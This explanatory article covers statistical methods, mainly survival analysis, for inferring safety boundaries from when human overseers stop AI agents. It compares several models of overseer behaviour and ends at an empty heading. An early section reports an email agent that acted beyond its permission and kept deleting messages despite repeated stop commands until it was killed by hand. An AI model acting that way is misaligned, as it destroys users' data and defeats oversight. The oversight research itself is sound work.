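# Inferring safety constraints from when human overseers halt an AI agent

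## What a stop records, and the basics of time-to-event analysis

An AI agent is a program or robot that carries out a task through a series of its own actions. People who give work to an agent usually keep the power to halt it. An overseer is a person who watches the agent and can halt it, and a stop is the act of halting it. To infer safety constraints from stops, an analyst collects the moments at which overseers stopped an agent and tries to work out which situations those overseers consider unsafe.

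Learning from stops is attractive because people can often recognise a danger they could not have defined. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of surgical robots, whose handling of soft tissue is hard to put into a formula, and small drones, which one person will let fly past at a speed that alarms another. St、data can be analysed with existing statistical methods, known as time-to-event analysis, survival analysis or event history analysis, which deal with whether and when something happens. Overseers often stop an agent by pressing a button, and experimental psychologists already apply these methods to button presses, as biostatisticians do to deaths and sociologists to marriages (Panis, Schmidt and colleagues, *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, 2020).

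### A stop in practice

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, used an open-source agent called OpenClaw on her email. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced her account of what followed. Her inbox was so large that the software compacted the conversation, replacing its earlier parts with a summary that left out her instruction. The agent began deleting messages in bulk. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 to stop in capital letters. The agent kept deleting messages, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), terminated it there.

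The time of that final act alone tells an analyst little about what Yue considered unsafe. She had objected in words at least two minutes or so earlier, and her question at 6:00 suggests that she had already seen something she disliked. The agent had first broken her rule even earlier, when it made a deletion she had not approved. We can see this gap because Yue had typed out her rule beforehand. Usually the analyst has no such rule, and if he treats the moment of the stop as the moment of the danger, he will count many unwanted deletions as acceptable.

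The runs that Yue did not stop are also evidence about the behaviour she was content with. The Daily Star reported in *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* that the same arrangement had worked on a test inbox for weeks, and a file containing only her stops would leave those weeks out.

### Stops, corrections and approvals

Overseers can intervene in ways other than stopping an agent, and these leave different traces. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a programming agent, describes three kinds of intervention. Pressing the Esc key cancels whatever the agent is running, and it waits for instructions. If the user types a correction instead, the agent keeps running, reads the message once its current operations finish, and adjusts before the next step. In manual mode, the agent asks permission before it edits a file or runs a command. Of these,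 only pressing Esc produces a stop. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems. It lists the ability to override or reverse an output separately from the ability to interrupt the system with a "stop" button that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A correction carries more information than a stop because the overseer shows what the agent should do instead. A stop conveys only that the behaviour should not continue. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) stress this limit in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, where they treat emergency stops as constraints on an agent's policy. But ending a run is easier than steering the robot back, which is why Feldman and colleagues ask people only to end a run when it becomes unsafe.

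An approval prompt also differs from a stop in that the agent waits for the overseer's answer, so every prompt yields a verdict on one particular action. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) used similar verdicts in an early paper, *Trial without Error*, training a classifier on a human's decisions to block or allow each action in Atari games. When an agent runs freely and nobody stops it at step 3, the overseer may have approved of step 3 or may not have been watching. This ambiguity causes much of the statistical difficulty of analysing stops.

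Stops are nevertheless becoming the more important record, because interruptions make up more of the evidence available to analysts when people approve fewer actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages. The usual starting mode in Claude Code has since become an automatic one, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user.

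### States, hazards and runs that end early

A run is one execution of a task, and a step is one action within it. The state describes the details of the situation at a given step that bear on safety. For a drone, these are its position and speed; for an email agent, they might be the contents of the inbox, the next command and what the user has agreed to. The states the overseer would not accept form the unsafe set, and the edge of that set is the boundary. "Unsafe" refers to the overseer's own judgement, and the analyst never observes the set directly.

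Feldman and colleagues model a simple case. A run of their robot ends when it reaches its goal, when it first enters the unsafe set, or when time runs out, and they assume that the human observer stops it whenever it enters the unsafe set. The last state of each stopped run is then the first unsafe state it entered, so an analyst could identify unsafe states directly from these last states. The model also allows for an observer who stops the robot early, when a collision looks imminent, in which case the recovered region reflects that person's caution. Yue was slower to react, and most people watching a fast agent will be too. A more realistic overseer notices an unsafe state with some probability at each step, and describing such an overseer requires the vocabulary of time-to-event analysis.

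Let T be the step at which the stop comes. The hazard at step t is the probability of a stop at that step, given that the run has got that far without one:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

The survival function, S(t) = P(T > t), is the probability that a run has had no stop up to and including step t. It follows from the hazard by a short argument, which *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) sets out for patients and which works equally well for agents. A run gets past step 1 with probability 1 − h(1). Having got past step 1, it gets past step 2 with probability 1 − h(2), so it gets past both with probability (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)). Each further step adds a factor:

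S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

For a stop to fall exactly at step t, the run must first get past step t − 1, and the overseer must then stop it:

P(T = t) = h(t) × S(t − 1)

These formulas are for discrete time, in which the hazard is a probability between 0 and 1. In continuous time, the hazard is a rate, which is harder to estimate. Panis and colleagues say estimating it requires at least 1,000 trials for one person in one condition. If an agent acts in steps, the analyst can use the discrete-time formulas instead.

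To estimate the hazard at a step, the analyst divides the number of stops at that step by the risk set, the number of runs still going when the step begins. Dividing by the total number of runs instead can reverse the trend. Panis and colleagues tabulate 220 trials in which one person pressed a key to report which way an arrow pointed, with the time after the arrow appeared cut into 40-millisecond slices. The person responded in 48 trials between 400 and 440 milliseconds and in 32 between 480 and 520, a fall from 22% to 15% of all trials. But 134 trials were still open at the start of the earlier slice and only 49 at the start of the later one, so the person's chance of responding in a trial that was still open, the hazard, rose from 0.36 to 0.65.

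In four of those trials, the person had not responded when recording ended at 600 milliseconds. Statisticians call such trials censored, because the analyst knows only that any event would have come later. An agent run that finishes at step 4 without a stop is also censored. *NeuralSurv* (Monod, Micheli and Bhatt, 2025) uses the usual record, which is a pair containing the time at which observation ended and a flag for whether the event or censoring ended it. The run that finished at step 4 counts in the risk sets of steps 1 to 4 and then drops out, so the analyst uses only what was observed. This works only if the runs that drop out resemble those that continue, apart from differences the analyst has measured. Panis and colleagues give equipment failure as an example of a harmless reason for dropping out, but the condition would fail if an overseer shut down early precisely those runs that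 were about to go wrong.

### A running example

Suppose that an agent's actions have a risk level, which starts at 0 and rises by one per step, so that the number of the step is also the level. Levels 6 and above are unsafe. The overseer never stops the agent below 6, and from 6 on stops it with probability 0.4 at each step. In 1,000 runs, the numbers to expect are these:

| Level | Runs still going | Stops | Hazard | Share of all runs | Survival function |
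|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 7 | 600 | 240 | 0.4 | 0.240 | 0.360 |
| 8 | 360 | 144 | 0.4 | 0.144 | 0.216 |
| 9 | 216 | 86 | 0.4 | 0.086 | 0.130 |

The stops occur at a mean level of 7.5. An analyst who took this average for the boundary would declare levels 6 and 7 safe, though the overseer accepts neither. The average is too high because the overseer lets some unsafe steps go by before stopping the agent, on average (1 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 1.5 of them. If a more attentive overseer stopped the agent with probability 0.8, the mean would be 6.25; with a less attentive one at 0.2, it would be 10. The boundary is at 6 for all three. The average depends on both where the boundary is and how quickly the overseer acts on it, and averaging more data will not separate the two.

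The hazard is 0 up to level 5 and 0.4 from level 6. The position of this jump gives the boundary, and its height separately measures how readily the overseer stops an unsafe run. The raw shares also peak at level 6, but they then fall from 0.40 to 0.24 to 0.144. This could wrongly suggest that the overseer objects less to level 8 than to level 6, when she is equally likely to stop a run that reaches either level.

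In data this clean, the lowest level at which any stop occurred is also 6, and finding it takes no statistics. But a single accidental press at level 2 would move the lowest stop to 2, whereas the estimated hazard at level 2 would be one in a thousand, too low to mistake for a boundary.

Smaller samples make the estimate of the jump noisier but don't shift the jump's location. With 50 runs, all 50 are still going at level 6, where the standard error of the hazard is about 0.07. By level 9 only about 11 remain, and the standard error has doubled. The estimate is therefore most precise at the boundary, where the analyst needs it, as long as few runs end before reaching it.

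Real stops differ from this example in four ways. First, they can arrive late. If every stop took two steps to arrive, the hazard would jump at 8, and the analyst would place the line two levels too high, with no way to detect the error from the data. Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, can measure the corresponding delay in automatic alarms because their data record when each change occurred, but nobody records when an agent crosses an overseer's line. Second, many runs end before any stop, which is called censoring. Miyagawa and Ebihara show that averaging only over the runs in which an alarm sounded tends to give too short a time. Third, overseers also stop agents for reasons other than danger. In Anthropic's sample of interruptions, 17% happened because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much,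 and in the running example such impatience would put stops at levels 0 to 5. Fourth, overseers differ from one another. If one person's line is at 4 and another's is at 8, the hazard for their pooled stops will jump at 4 and again at 8, but not at 6, the average of their two lines.

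## How overseers decide when to stop an agent

The overseer in the running example responds only to present danger, and Feldman and colleagues ask their observers to do much the same. But people who watch machines also look ahead, compare what the machine does with what they would do themselves, and lose patience. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) have written formulas for the probability of a stop that account for these habits, and some have tested their formulas against real people. An analyst has to choose among the formulas because the boundary inferred from a stop depends on what the overseer was responding to.

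### Expected danger

Someone who sees a drone flying towards a wall will usually stop it before it gets there. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model an overseer of this kind. They give each state and action a cost, which is higher the more dangerous it is, and suppose that the overseer estimates how much cost the agent will run up if it carries on. The probability that she stops it in state s is

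P(stop | s, π) = 1 − exp(−a × C(s))

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, and C(s) is the expected discounted future cost:

C(s) = E[cost now + γ × (cost one step ahead) + γ² × (cost two steps ahead) + …]

If she expects no cost, she never stops the agent, and as the expected cost grows, the probability that she stops it approaches 1. The same expression converts a continuous-time rate, here a × C(s), into a probability over one step. Strictly, π is the policy the overseer believes the agent has. If the drone was about to turn but she doesn't know that, she will stop it anyway.

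Two numbers describe the overseer's caution. The first, a, scales her response to any given expected cost. *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback* (Tschiatschek, Poletti and Testolin, 2023), a poster on the same work, calls it her "worriedness". The second, the discount factor γ, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead she looks. A danger 34 steps away weighs about half as much as an immediate one when γ is 0.98, as does a danger only two steps away when γ is 0.7.

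Raising either number brings stops forward. To see how, let each step at level 6 or above in the running example cost 1, and each step below it cost nothing. The table gives the hazard for three overseers, all with their boundary at 6:

| Level | a = 0.51, γ close to 0 | a = 0.51, γ = 0.5 | a = 1.02, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
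| 3 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| 6 and above | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Share of runs stopped before level 6 | 0% | 63% | 87% |

The overseer with γ close to 0 doesn't look ahead, and her hazards are the same as in the original running example. When γ is 0.5, the hazard no longer jumps sharply at level 6. It rises gradually and levels off there, so the boundary is the level at which the hazard stops rising. An analyst who took the boundary to be the level at which stops begin would place it far too low.

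Doubling a moves the curve one level earlier, so a worried overseer can leave almost the same record as a calmer one with a stricter boundary. For example, the worried overseer with a boundary at 6 has exactly the same hazards up to level 5 as a calmer one (a = 0.51) with a boundary at 5. They differ only from level 6 on, where the hazard is 0.87 for the worried overseer and 0.64 for the calmer one, and only 13% of the worried overseer's runs get that far.

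Poletti and colleagues tested whether an agent could infer costs from when an overseer stopped it. They described states by a set of features and used Bayesian inference to estimate how much each feature contributed to the cost, using both the stops and the runs that were not stopped. They ran the test in OpenAI's Safety Gym, where a simulated agent crosses a plane with five fixed hazards to reach a goal. The agent had already learned to reach the goal quickly but not to avoid the hazards. After 100 interactions with a simulated overseer, who gave ten pieces of feedback each time, it earned about five times as much cumulative reward as the best agent trained without feedback. But the simulated overseer followed the formula, with a = 1 and γ = 0.8, so the experiment did not test whether people decide when to stop an agent in this way.

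Poletti and colleagues surveyed 100 volunteers. Each judged nine videos of 5,000 time steps, in which the agent hit at most one hazard, and reported whether they would stop it and at which time step. The researchers plotted the answers for four of the videos against the formula's stopping times, keeping a at 1 and trying several discount factors from 0.7 to 0.98. In every plotted video except the second, the median human time was close to the formula's time for at least one discount factor. This test was fairly lenient, because the formula had several chances to come close in each video. The volunteers also had an easier task than a real overseer, since naming a time step in a recording doesn't require quick reactions.

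*Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams* (McPherson, Scobee and colleagues, 2018) presents an older model of anticipation. It assumes that the overseer has a mental picture, possibly a wrong one, of how the robot can move. She uses it to judge which states still let the robot avoid an obstacle, adds a safety margin, and intervenes when the robot reaches the boundary of the resulting region. Her errors follow a normal distribution, so she is early as often as late. Under this model, the average of her stopping points is the best estimate of her boundary. In the running example, the average was 1.5 levels too high because that overseer could be late but never early. Whether an analyst can average stopping points therefore depends on how the overseer decides when to stop.

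McPherson and colleagues showed participants simulated cars driving towards an obstacle and asked them to decide where to intervene. In 397 of 440 interventions, the car could still have avoided the obstacle, and in 115 it could have avoided one twice as large. The first figure is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers excluded participants if the line fitted to their interventions was less cautious than the car's real limits. The participants then supervised teams of cars. From the earlier interventions, the researchers predicted that cars keeping to a participant's own line would prompt 55% as many needless interventions as cars keeping to the real limits. The observed figure was 58%, which is good support for a model fitted on one task and tested on another.

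### Comparison with one's own action

A skilled operator may ask whether she could do better than the robot. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build their model on this question. It describes takeovers, in which a person seizes the controls, does part of the task and hands them back. If the person would choose a particular action of her own, the probability that she takes over is

P(takeover | s, own action) = Φ(Q(s, own action) − E[Q(s, robot's action)] − c)

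Q(s, action) is the value of taking an action in state s, counting its later consequences. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability and turns 0 into one half. The person has to decide before she sees what the robot does, so the expected value of its action comes from her mental model of it. The constant c stands for the effort of taking over. She takes over half the time if her own action looks better by exactly c, 84% of the time if the advantage is one unit larger, and 16% of the time if it is one unit smaller. Averaging over the actions she might choose gives the overall probability that she takes over. Korkmaz and Bıyık show how the stakes matter with the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic.

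Pronovost and colleagues use a similar but blunter rule for their simulated overseers, who stop the agent whenever the best action's value exceeds that of the agent's action by more than a threshold. They calculate each action's value assuming that an expert acts from then on. This assumption delays intervention considerably, because a mistake that an expert could undo at the next step barely lowers an action's value. Suppose that an expert in the running example could hold the risk level steady. Letting the agent climb from 2 to 3 then loses no value, since the expert could hold it at 3. The agent's action becomes worse than the best action only at level 5, when the next step leads to 6, so this overseer intervenes at the last safe moment. Poletti and colleagues' overseer becomes uneasy much sooner, because she expects the agent to go on behaving as it has so far.

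Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their model with ten people, who supervised a robot arm as it pushed an octagonal block through the matching hole in a box. The participants intervened around 30–40% of the time. The model predicted these interventions better than both a baseline that always predicted no intervention and a neural network trained to classify interventions from earlier data. This result supports modelling the overseer's decision rather than just classifying steps, although it comes from one task and a small group. Interventions also differ slightly from stops, because every step under human control counts as an intervention, whereas a stop happens once per run.

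Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state, so it doesn't account for people who wait to see whether the robot will recover. They also assume that people have an accurate idea of what the robot will do. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, report from their earlier work that people tended to intervene earlier, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot appeared more competent. Korkmaz and Bıyık's formula implies the opposite, because a person who thinks highly of a robot should expect more from its next action and take over later.

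### A choice between two futures

It is also possible to treat a stop as economists treat a purchase, as a choice that reveals what the person prefers. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot that proposes an action and waits. The action is worth U to the human, and switching the robot off is worth 0. A perfectly rational human presses the switch only if U is negative. A human who makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake, presses it with probability

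P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(U / β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. When the action is worth nothing either way, she presses half the time. When it would do harm of 2β, she presses 88% of the time. If β is very large, her choice is close to a coin toss and a stop carries almost no information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone in a self-driving car, whose use of an off switch would say little about the driving.

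Their game has a single move, so it has no timing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extend the idea to whole runs. In their account, an overseer who stops the agent at step t chooses between two trajectories. In one the agent stays where it is for the rest of the run, and in the other it completes its plan. Writing R for the total reward of a trajectory and b for how reliably the overseer picks the better one,

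P(stop at t) = exp(b × R(halt at t)) / [exp(b × R(halt at t)) + exp(b × R(complete the plan))]

If the overseer chooses perfectly, a stop at step t implies that halting is at least as good as completing the plan. When rewards add up over steps, the rewards before step t cancel out because both trajectories share them. The stop is then evidence about how the rest of the plan compares with standing still, but it does not show where in the rest of the plan the danger lies.

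Hardly any overseer would time a halt in the way predicted. In the running example, take a plan that runs from level 0 to level 9, with a penalty of 1 for each step at level 6 or above and no other rewards. Halting at any level up to 5 avoids all four unsafe levels, so the overseer is just as likely to stop the agent at level 0 as at level 5. From level 6 on, halting leaves the agent in an unsafe state, which is as bad as continuing, so the probability of halting drops to one half.

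The list of options is incomplete, because a real overseer at level 0 can also let the agent work and stop it later. If the work is useful and she reacts quickly, that is her best choice. An analyst who leaves out this option will treat every step without a stop as approval of the whole remaining plan, when the overseer may only have been waiting. Jeon and colleagues warn that an analyst may get an unstated set of options wrong. They also point out that the options can include other kinds of feedback, so a person who switches a robot off when she could have corrected it reveals something by that choice.

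### Stalled progress

Some overseers respond to what the agent has failed to do. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) asked eight people who had experience controlling robots remotely to supervise a simulated robot arm as it learned three manipulation tasks, producing 24 runs and about 200,000 transitions, or single steps. For each task, they trained a reference value function, V*, which scores how close a state is to success.

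They first compared the value of the arm's action with the value of the best available action. The ratio was nearly the same at the moments when people took over as at other moments, contrary to what a rule based on poor individual actions would predict. What did differ was recent progress, measured as the change in V* over the preceding steps. It was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task. Their model therefore uses only two probabilities:

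P(takeover at t) = p₁ if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and p₂ otherwise

Here k is the number of steps the person looks back, δ is the least progress she will tolerate, and p₁ is larger than p₂. She tends to take over after the arm has made little progress, or lost progress, over k steps. In this model, she therefore acts some time after the trouble starts, as she would if small errors had to accumulate first.

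Teegavarapu and colleagues checked the rule on human data they had held back. Precision is the share of predicted interventions that really happened, and recall is the share of real interventions that the rule predicted:

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Little recent progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |
| Poor current action | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |

The progress rule did best on both measures, with about twice the precision of random guessing. But more than four in five of the interventions it predicted did not happen, so most of the variation in when people step in remains unexplained. The rule did better at the coarser task of ranking learning algorithms. When the researchers used it in place of people, it ranked six algorithms in the same order as real supervisors had.

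These were takeovers, not safety halts, and they happened while the arm was learning manipulation tasks such as lifting an object. V* rewards only success and has no term for danger, so the results show what people do when the main risk is that nothing gets done. They may behave differently when a robot is near a person. The study also describes its participants as intervening when they judged the robot unsuccessful or too slow to make progress. If they were also instructed to do this, the instruction partly explains the finding. Individual actions may have mattered little only because a robot arm can usually undo a bad movement with the next one. An email agent that deletes an inbox can't undo it that way, so a single action could matter far more than the recent trend.

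Other studies partially support the progress model. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices supervising a mobile robot relied on clear signs such as the robot stopping or failing to progress, and one participant waited before intervening to give the robot time to recover. The programmers who interrupt Claude because it is slow or hanging seem to be responding to similar signs.

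The evidence from Wang and colleagues is more mixed. They analysed 3,585 physical corrections by 120 people, who watched a robot arm place shapes into matching holes. A model with seven features of the arm's motion predicted the timing of corrections better than a model that used only the efficiency of its path. Removing distance to the goal from the seven features improved the predictions, except when the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the movement. This doesn't rule out progress as a trigger, because distance at one moment is different from progress over a period, and some of the features that did help measured whether the arm was heading the right way. Wang and colleagues also conclude that people respond to the history of the motion and not just to its current state, but their comparison doesn't isolate this because both models had access to the history.

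### Where each reading puts the boundary

Suppose that an overseer stops the agent at level 6, and the analyst knows nothing else about her. The boundary could be in several places:

| What she responded to | Model | Likely position of the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Present danger | Feldman and colleagues | Level 6 or lower |
| Expected danger | Poletti and colleagues, McPherson and colleagues | Often above 6, depending on her caution |
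| A poor next action | Korkmaz and Bıyık, Pronovost and colleagues | Often just ahead, at level 7 |
| A bad remaining plan | Jeon and colleagues | Somewhere in the rest of the plan |
| Stalled progress | Teegavarapu and colleagues | Unknown |

When overseers halt an agent because they expect danger, there are two boundaries, one around the harmful states and a wider one around the states from which the overseers fear harm. McPherson and colleagues estimate the wider boundary, which is the right choice for building robots that don't alarm their supervisors. An analyst who wants to know what people consider harmful needs the narrower boundary, and has to correct for the overseers' caution to find it.

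Mistaking lack of progress for danger can do more damage. Pronovost and colleagues simulated an overseer who stopped a lunar lander only when it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. This overseer would let it hover indefinitely, but an impatient one would stop it. An analyst who took the impatient overseer's stops as signs of danger would conclude that hovering was unsafe, and an agent trained on that conclusion would learn to avoid a harmless state.

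Running the agent at different speeds can help distinguish these overseers. If the agent climbs two levels per step instead of one, an overseer who responds only to present danger still never stops it at level 4. For an overseer who looks ahead (a = 0.51, γ = 0.5), the hazard at level 4 rises from 0.23 to 0.40, because level 6 is now one step away instead of two. Letting the agent linger at any level reveals an impatient overseer. Changing the speed also distinguishes the worried overseer with a boundary at 6 from the calmer one with a boundary at 5. Both have a hazard of 0.40 at level 4 when the agent climbs one level per step, but at two levels per step the worried overseer's hazard rises to 0.64 while the calmer one's stays at 0.40.

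## The hazard model and its relation to a per-step classifier

Whatever an overseer responds to, an analyst can describe her behaviour by a hazard that depends on features of the current step, such as the risk level, the type of action or the agent's recent progress. The analyst fits this model by finding the parameter values that make the recorded stops most probable. Many programmers would instead use a more familiar method, a per-step classifier, which is trained to label each step as one that does or does not call for a stop. The two methods are the same calculation if the analyst sets them up alike, but in practice people seldom do, and the estimates then differ.

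### The likelihood of a set of runs

Suppose that the overseer stops run A at step 3, and that run B finishes at step 4 without a stop. The formulas for P(T = t) and S(t) give the probability of each outcome. For run A it is

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × h(3)

and for run B it is

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) × (1 − h(4))

A run stopped at step t contributes h(t) times the product of (1 − h) over the earlier steps, and an unstopped run contributes the product of (1 − h) over all its steps. The likelihood of the data set is the product of these contributions over all runs. The hazard at a given step can differ between runs because the step's features can differ.

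Each factor belongs to one step of one run, so the analyst can give each its own row. Let y be 1 if the overseer stopped the agent at that step and 0 if she did not:

| Run | Step | y | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 − h(1) |
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 − h(2) |
| A | 3 | 1 | h(3) |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 − h(1) |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1 − h(2) |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 − h(3) |
| B | 4 | 0 | 1 − h(4) |

Run A has no row for step 4, because nobody could stop it there. Taking the logarithm of the likelihood turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

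−log L = −Σ [y × log h + (1 − y) × log(1 − h)]

This sum over all the rows is the log-loss, which programmers minimise when they train a binary classifier. A hazard model and a per-step classifier therefore give identical estimates if they use the same rows, features and link function (the formula that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability).

Statisticians have used this result for more than forty years. According to course notes from the University of Notre Dame, the sociologist Paul Allison has pointed out since 1982 that basic logistic regression can handle some questions about the timing of events. Singer and Willett (1993) derived the estimators for educational researchers, using the careers of 3,941 special educators, and showed how to fit the model with standard logistic regression software.

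Efron (1988) connected the method to the Kaplan–Meier curve, the standard estimate of a survival function. Suppose the model has one free parameter per step and no other features. If n runs are still going at a step and the overseer stops d of them, their rows add d × log h + (n − d) × log(1 − h) to the log-likelihood. This term is highest when h = d/n, the number of stops divided by the risk set, as in the running example. Multiplying the values of 1 − h across steps gives the Kaplan–Meier curve. Efron showed that logistic regression approaches this curve as the number of parameters grows. A model with fewer parameters gives a smoother curve, which helps when few runs reach the later steps.

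The rows of one run depend on each other, since a 1 can only come last, but the method can still treat them as separate observations. *Survival prediction models* (Suresh, Severn and Ghosh, 2022) explains that the method doesn't assume independence. Each factor in the likelihood is a probability conditional on the run having got that far, and multiplying such probabilities is valid whether or not the steps are related. The dependence matters when the analyst tests the model, because resampling has to account for it, as *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* (Piller, Orsini and colleagues, 2026) points out. In practice, this means putting all the rows of a run in either the training data or the test data.

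Piller and colleagues also warn about a loss function, popular in deep learning, called cross-entropy. Log-loss is often called cross-entropy too, but the version they criticise differs from the likelihood above. It uses only part of the information from the runs in which the event occurred, and its predictions are biased.

### An example from agent logs

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) fitted this kind of model to 84,540 runs by agents built on language models. It studied the agent's own decision to end a run, not an overseer's, but the statistics are the same. The task was adapted from the marshmallow test, in which psychologists offer a child one sweet now or two if she waits. At each of 20 steps, the agent could wait or take one marshmallow, which ended the run. If it waited through all 20 steps, it got two. Those runs are censored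 at step 20, since nobody knows when the agent would have stopped waiting.

Their model is

log(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + β × x

where α_t is a separate parameter for each step and x stands for the experimental conditions and the family of language model. The α_t together form the baseline, the part of the hazard that depends only on time.

The agents took the marshmallow early in 14,025 runs, about one in six. They did so at the first step in 6.2% of runs, and after that the hazard averaged less than 0.01 per step. Without α_t, the model would give an average agent a hazard of just under 0.01 at every step, including the first, where the observed hazard is six times as high.

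Bogdanov and colleagues also told some agents to play a character. At any given step, the odds that an agent would end the run were 8.65 times as high for agents playing a child as for agents playing an adult, and 5.60 times as high for agents playing an old person. If an adult character's hazard were 0.005, a child's would be about 0.042.

The model assumes that these multipliers are the same at every step, so each family's curve can move up or down but all the curves have the same shape. This assumption is doubtful for the language models, because the survival curves that Bogdanov and colleagues plotted fall into three groups: some families hardly ever gave in, some gave in mostly at the start, and others gave in both early and late. The model would need a separate baseline for each family to capture this. The same problem is likely when analyzing stops across different overseers or tasks.

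### Where the two methods part

A hazard model has one row for each step at which the overseer could have stopped the agent. People who train classifiers often choose their rows more freely. If the log continues after the stop, perhaps because the agent tidies up, an analyst might keep those later steps and label them 0. In the running example, level 7 would then have 1,000 rows instead of 600, and the estimate would be the share of all runs stopped at that level (0.24) instead of the hazard (0.4). Discarding the runs without a stop raises the estimates, because it removes only rows labelled 0.

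Some classifiers also start from different labels. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) collects verdicts on whole trajectories so that the evaluator doesn't have to judge single states. It then treats the problem as classifying states, accepting that some of the labels will be wrong. Treating a stop as a verdict on the whole run in the same way, and labeling all its steps unsafe, would make even level 0 look unsafe in the running example, because the overseer eventually stops every run. In a hazard model, the steps before the stop keep the label 0, which is correct because she let them pass.

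Per-step classifiers often omit the step number. Suppose that an overseer stops unsafe actions with probability 0.4 during the first ten steps, and with probability 0.1 afterwards because her attention drifts. If the agent's unsafe deletions mostly come early and its unsafe payments mostly come late, a classifier without the step number will rate deletions as up to four times as likely to lead to a stop, though she objects to both equally. A model with a baseline hazard that varies by step can attribute the difference to time, provided that some deletions come late and some payments come early. Without that overlap, no model can separate the effect of time from the effect of action type. The running example has no such overlap, because the risk level always equals the step number. A separate parameter for each step would fit the stops perfectly and leave no variation for the risk level to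 explain. To separate the two effects, the analyst would need runs that start at different risk levels or climb at different speeds.

Analysts also often leave out history. The progress rule of Teegavarapu and colleagues, for example, depends on several earlier steps, so a classifier cannot learn it from the current action alone. Either method can use this history if the analyst adds a column for it. The column must contain only what was known before the step's outcome. This excludes the total length of the run and any angry message typed afterwards, which would predict stops extremely well but were not available when the overseer decided.

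### Rebalanced classes

Stops are usually rare, so a classifier can score well by never predicting one. Programmers therefore often give the rows labelled 1 more weight, so that the two labels count equally in training. The classifier's output then no longer estimates the actual probability of a stop at each step.

Take 10,000 rows with the same features, of which 100 are stops. The hazard is 0.01. To balance the classes, the programmer gives each stop a weight of 99, so that the stops count for 9,900 and so do the other rows. The classifier now reports 0.5. In terms of log-odds, the true value is ln(0.01 / 0.99) = −ln 99, or about −4.6, and the reported value is 0. Subtracting ln 99 from the reported log-odds restores the hazard. For any weight w and reported probability p, the correction is

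log-odds of h = log-odds of p − ln w

Keeping all the stops but only one in w of the other rows works equally well. In a logistic regression that fits the data well, rebalancing changes the constant term but not the effects of the features.

Without the correction, the survival function is badly wrong. At a hazard of 0.01 per step, 82% of runs get through 20 steps without a stop. At 0.5, about one in a million would.

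The classifier's boundary can also move. A classifier usually labels a step unsafe if the reported probability is above one half, which after balancing means that the hazard is above the average for all rows. Consider the overseer from the previous section who looks ahead (a = 0.51, γ = 0.5) and whose boundary is at 6. Her average hazard over the rows is about 0.17, so the balanced classifier puts its boundary at level 4, where her hazard is 0.23. Suppose she also watches the agent do harmless work, which she never interrupts, until only one row in a hundred is a stop. The average drops to 0.01, and the classifier labels even level 0 unsafe, because her hazard there is 0.016. She judges every level as she did before, so the corrected hazards at levels 0 to 9 are the same in both data sets, and the analyst can at least compare them and choose a threshold deliberately.

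### Separate reasons for stopping

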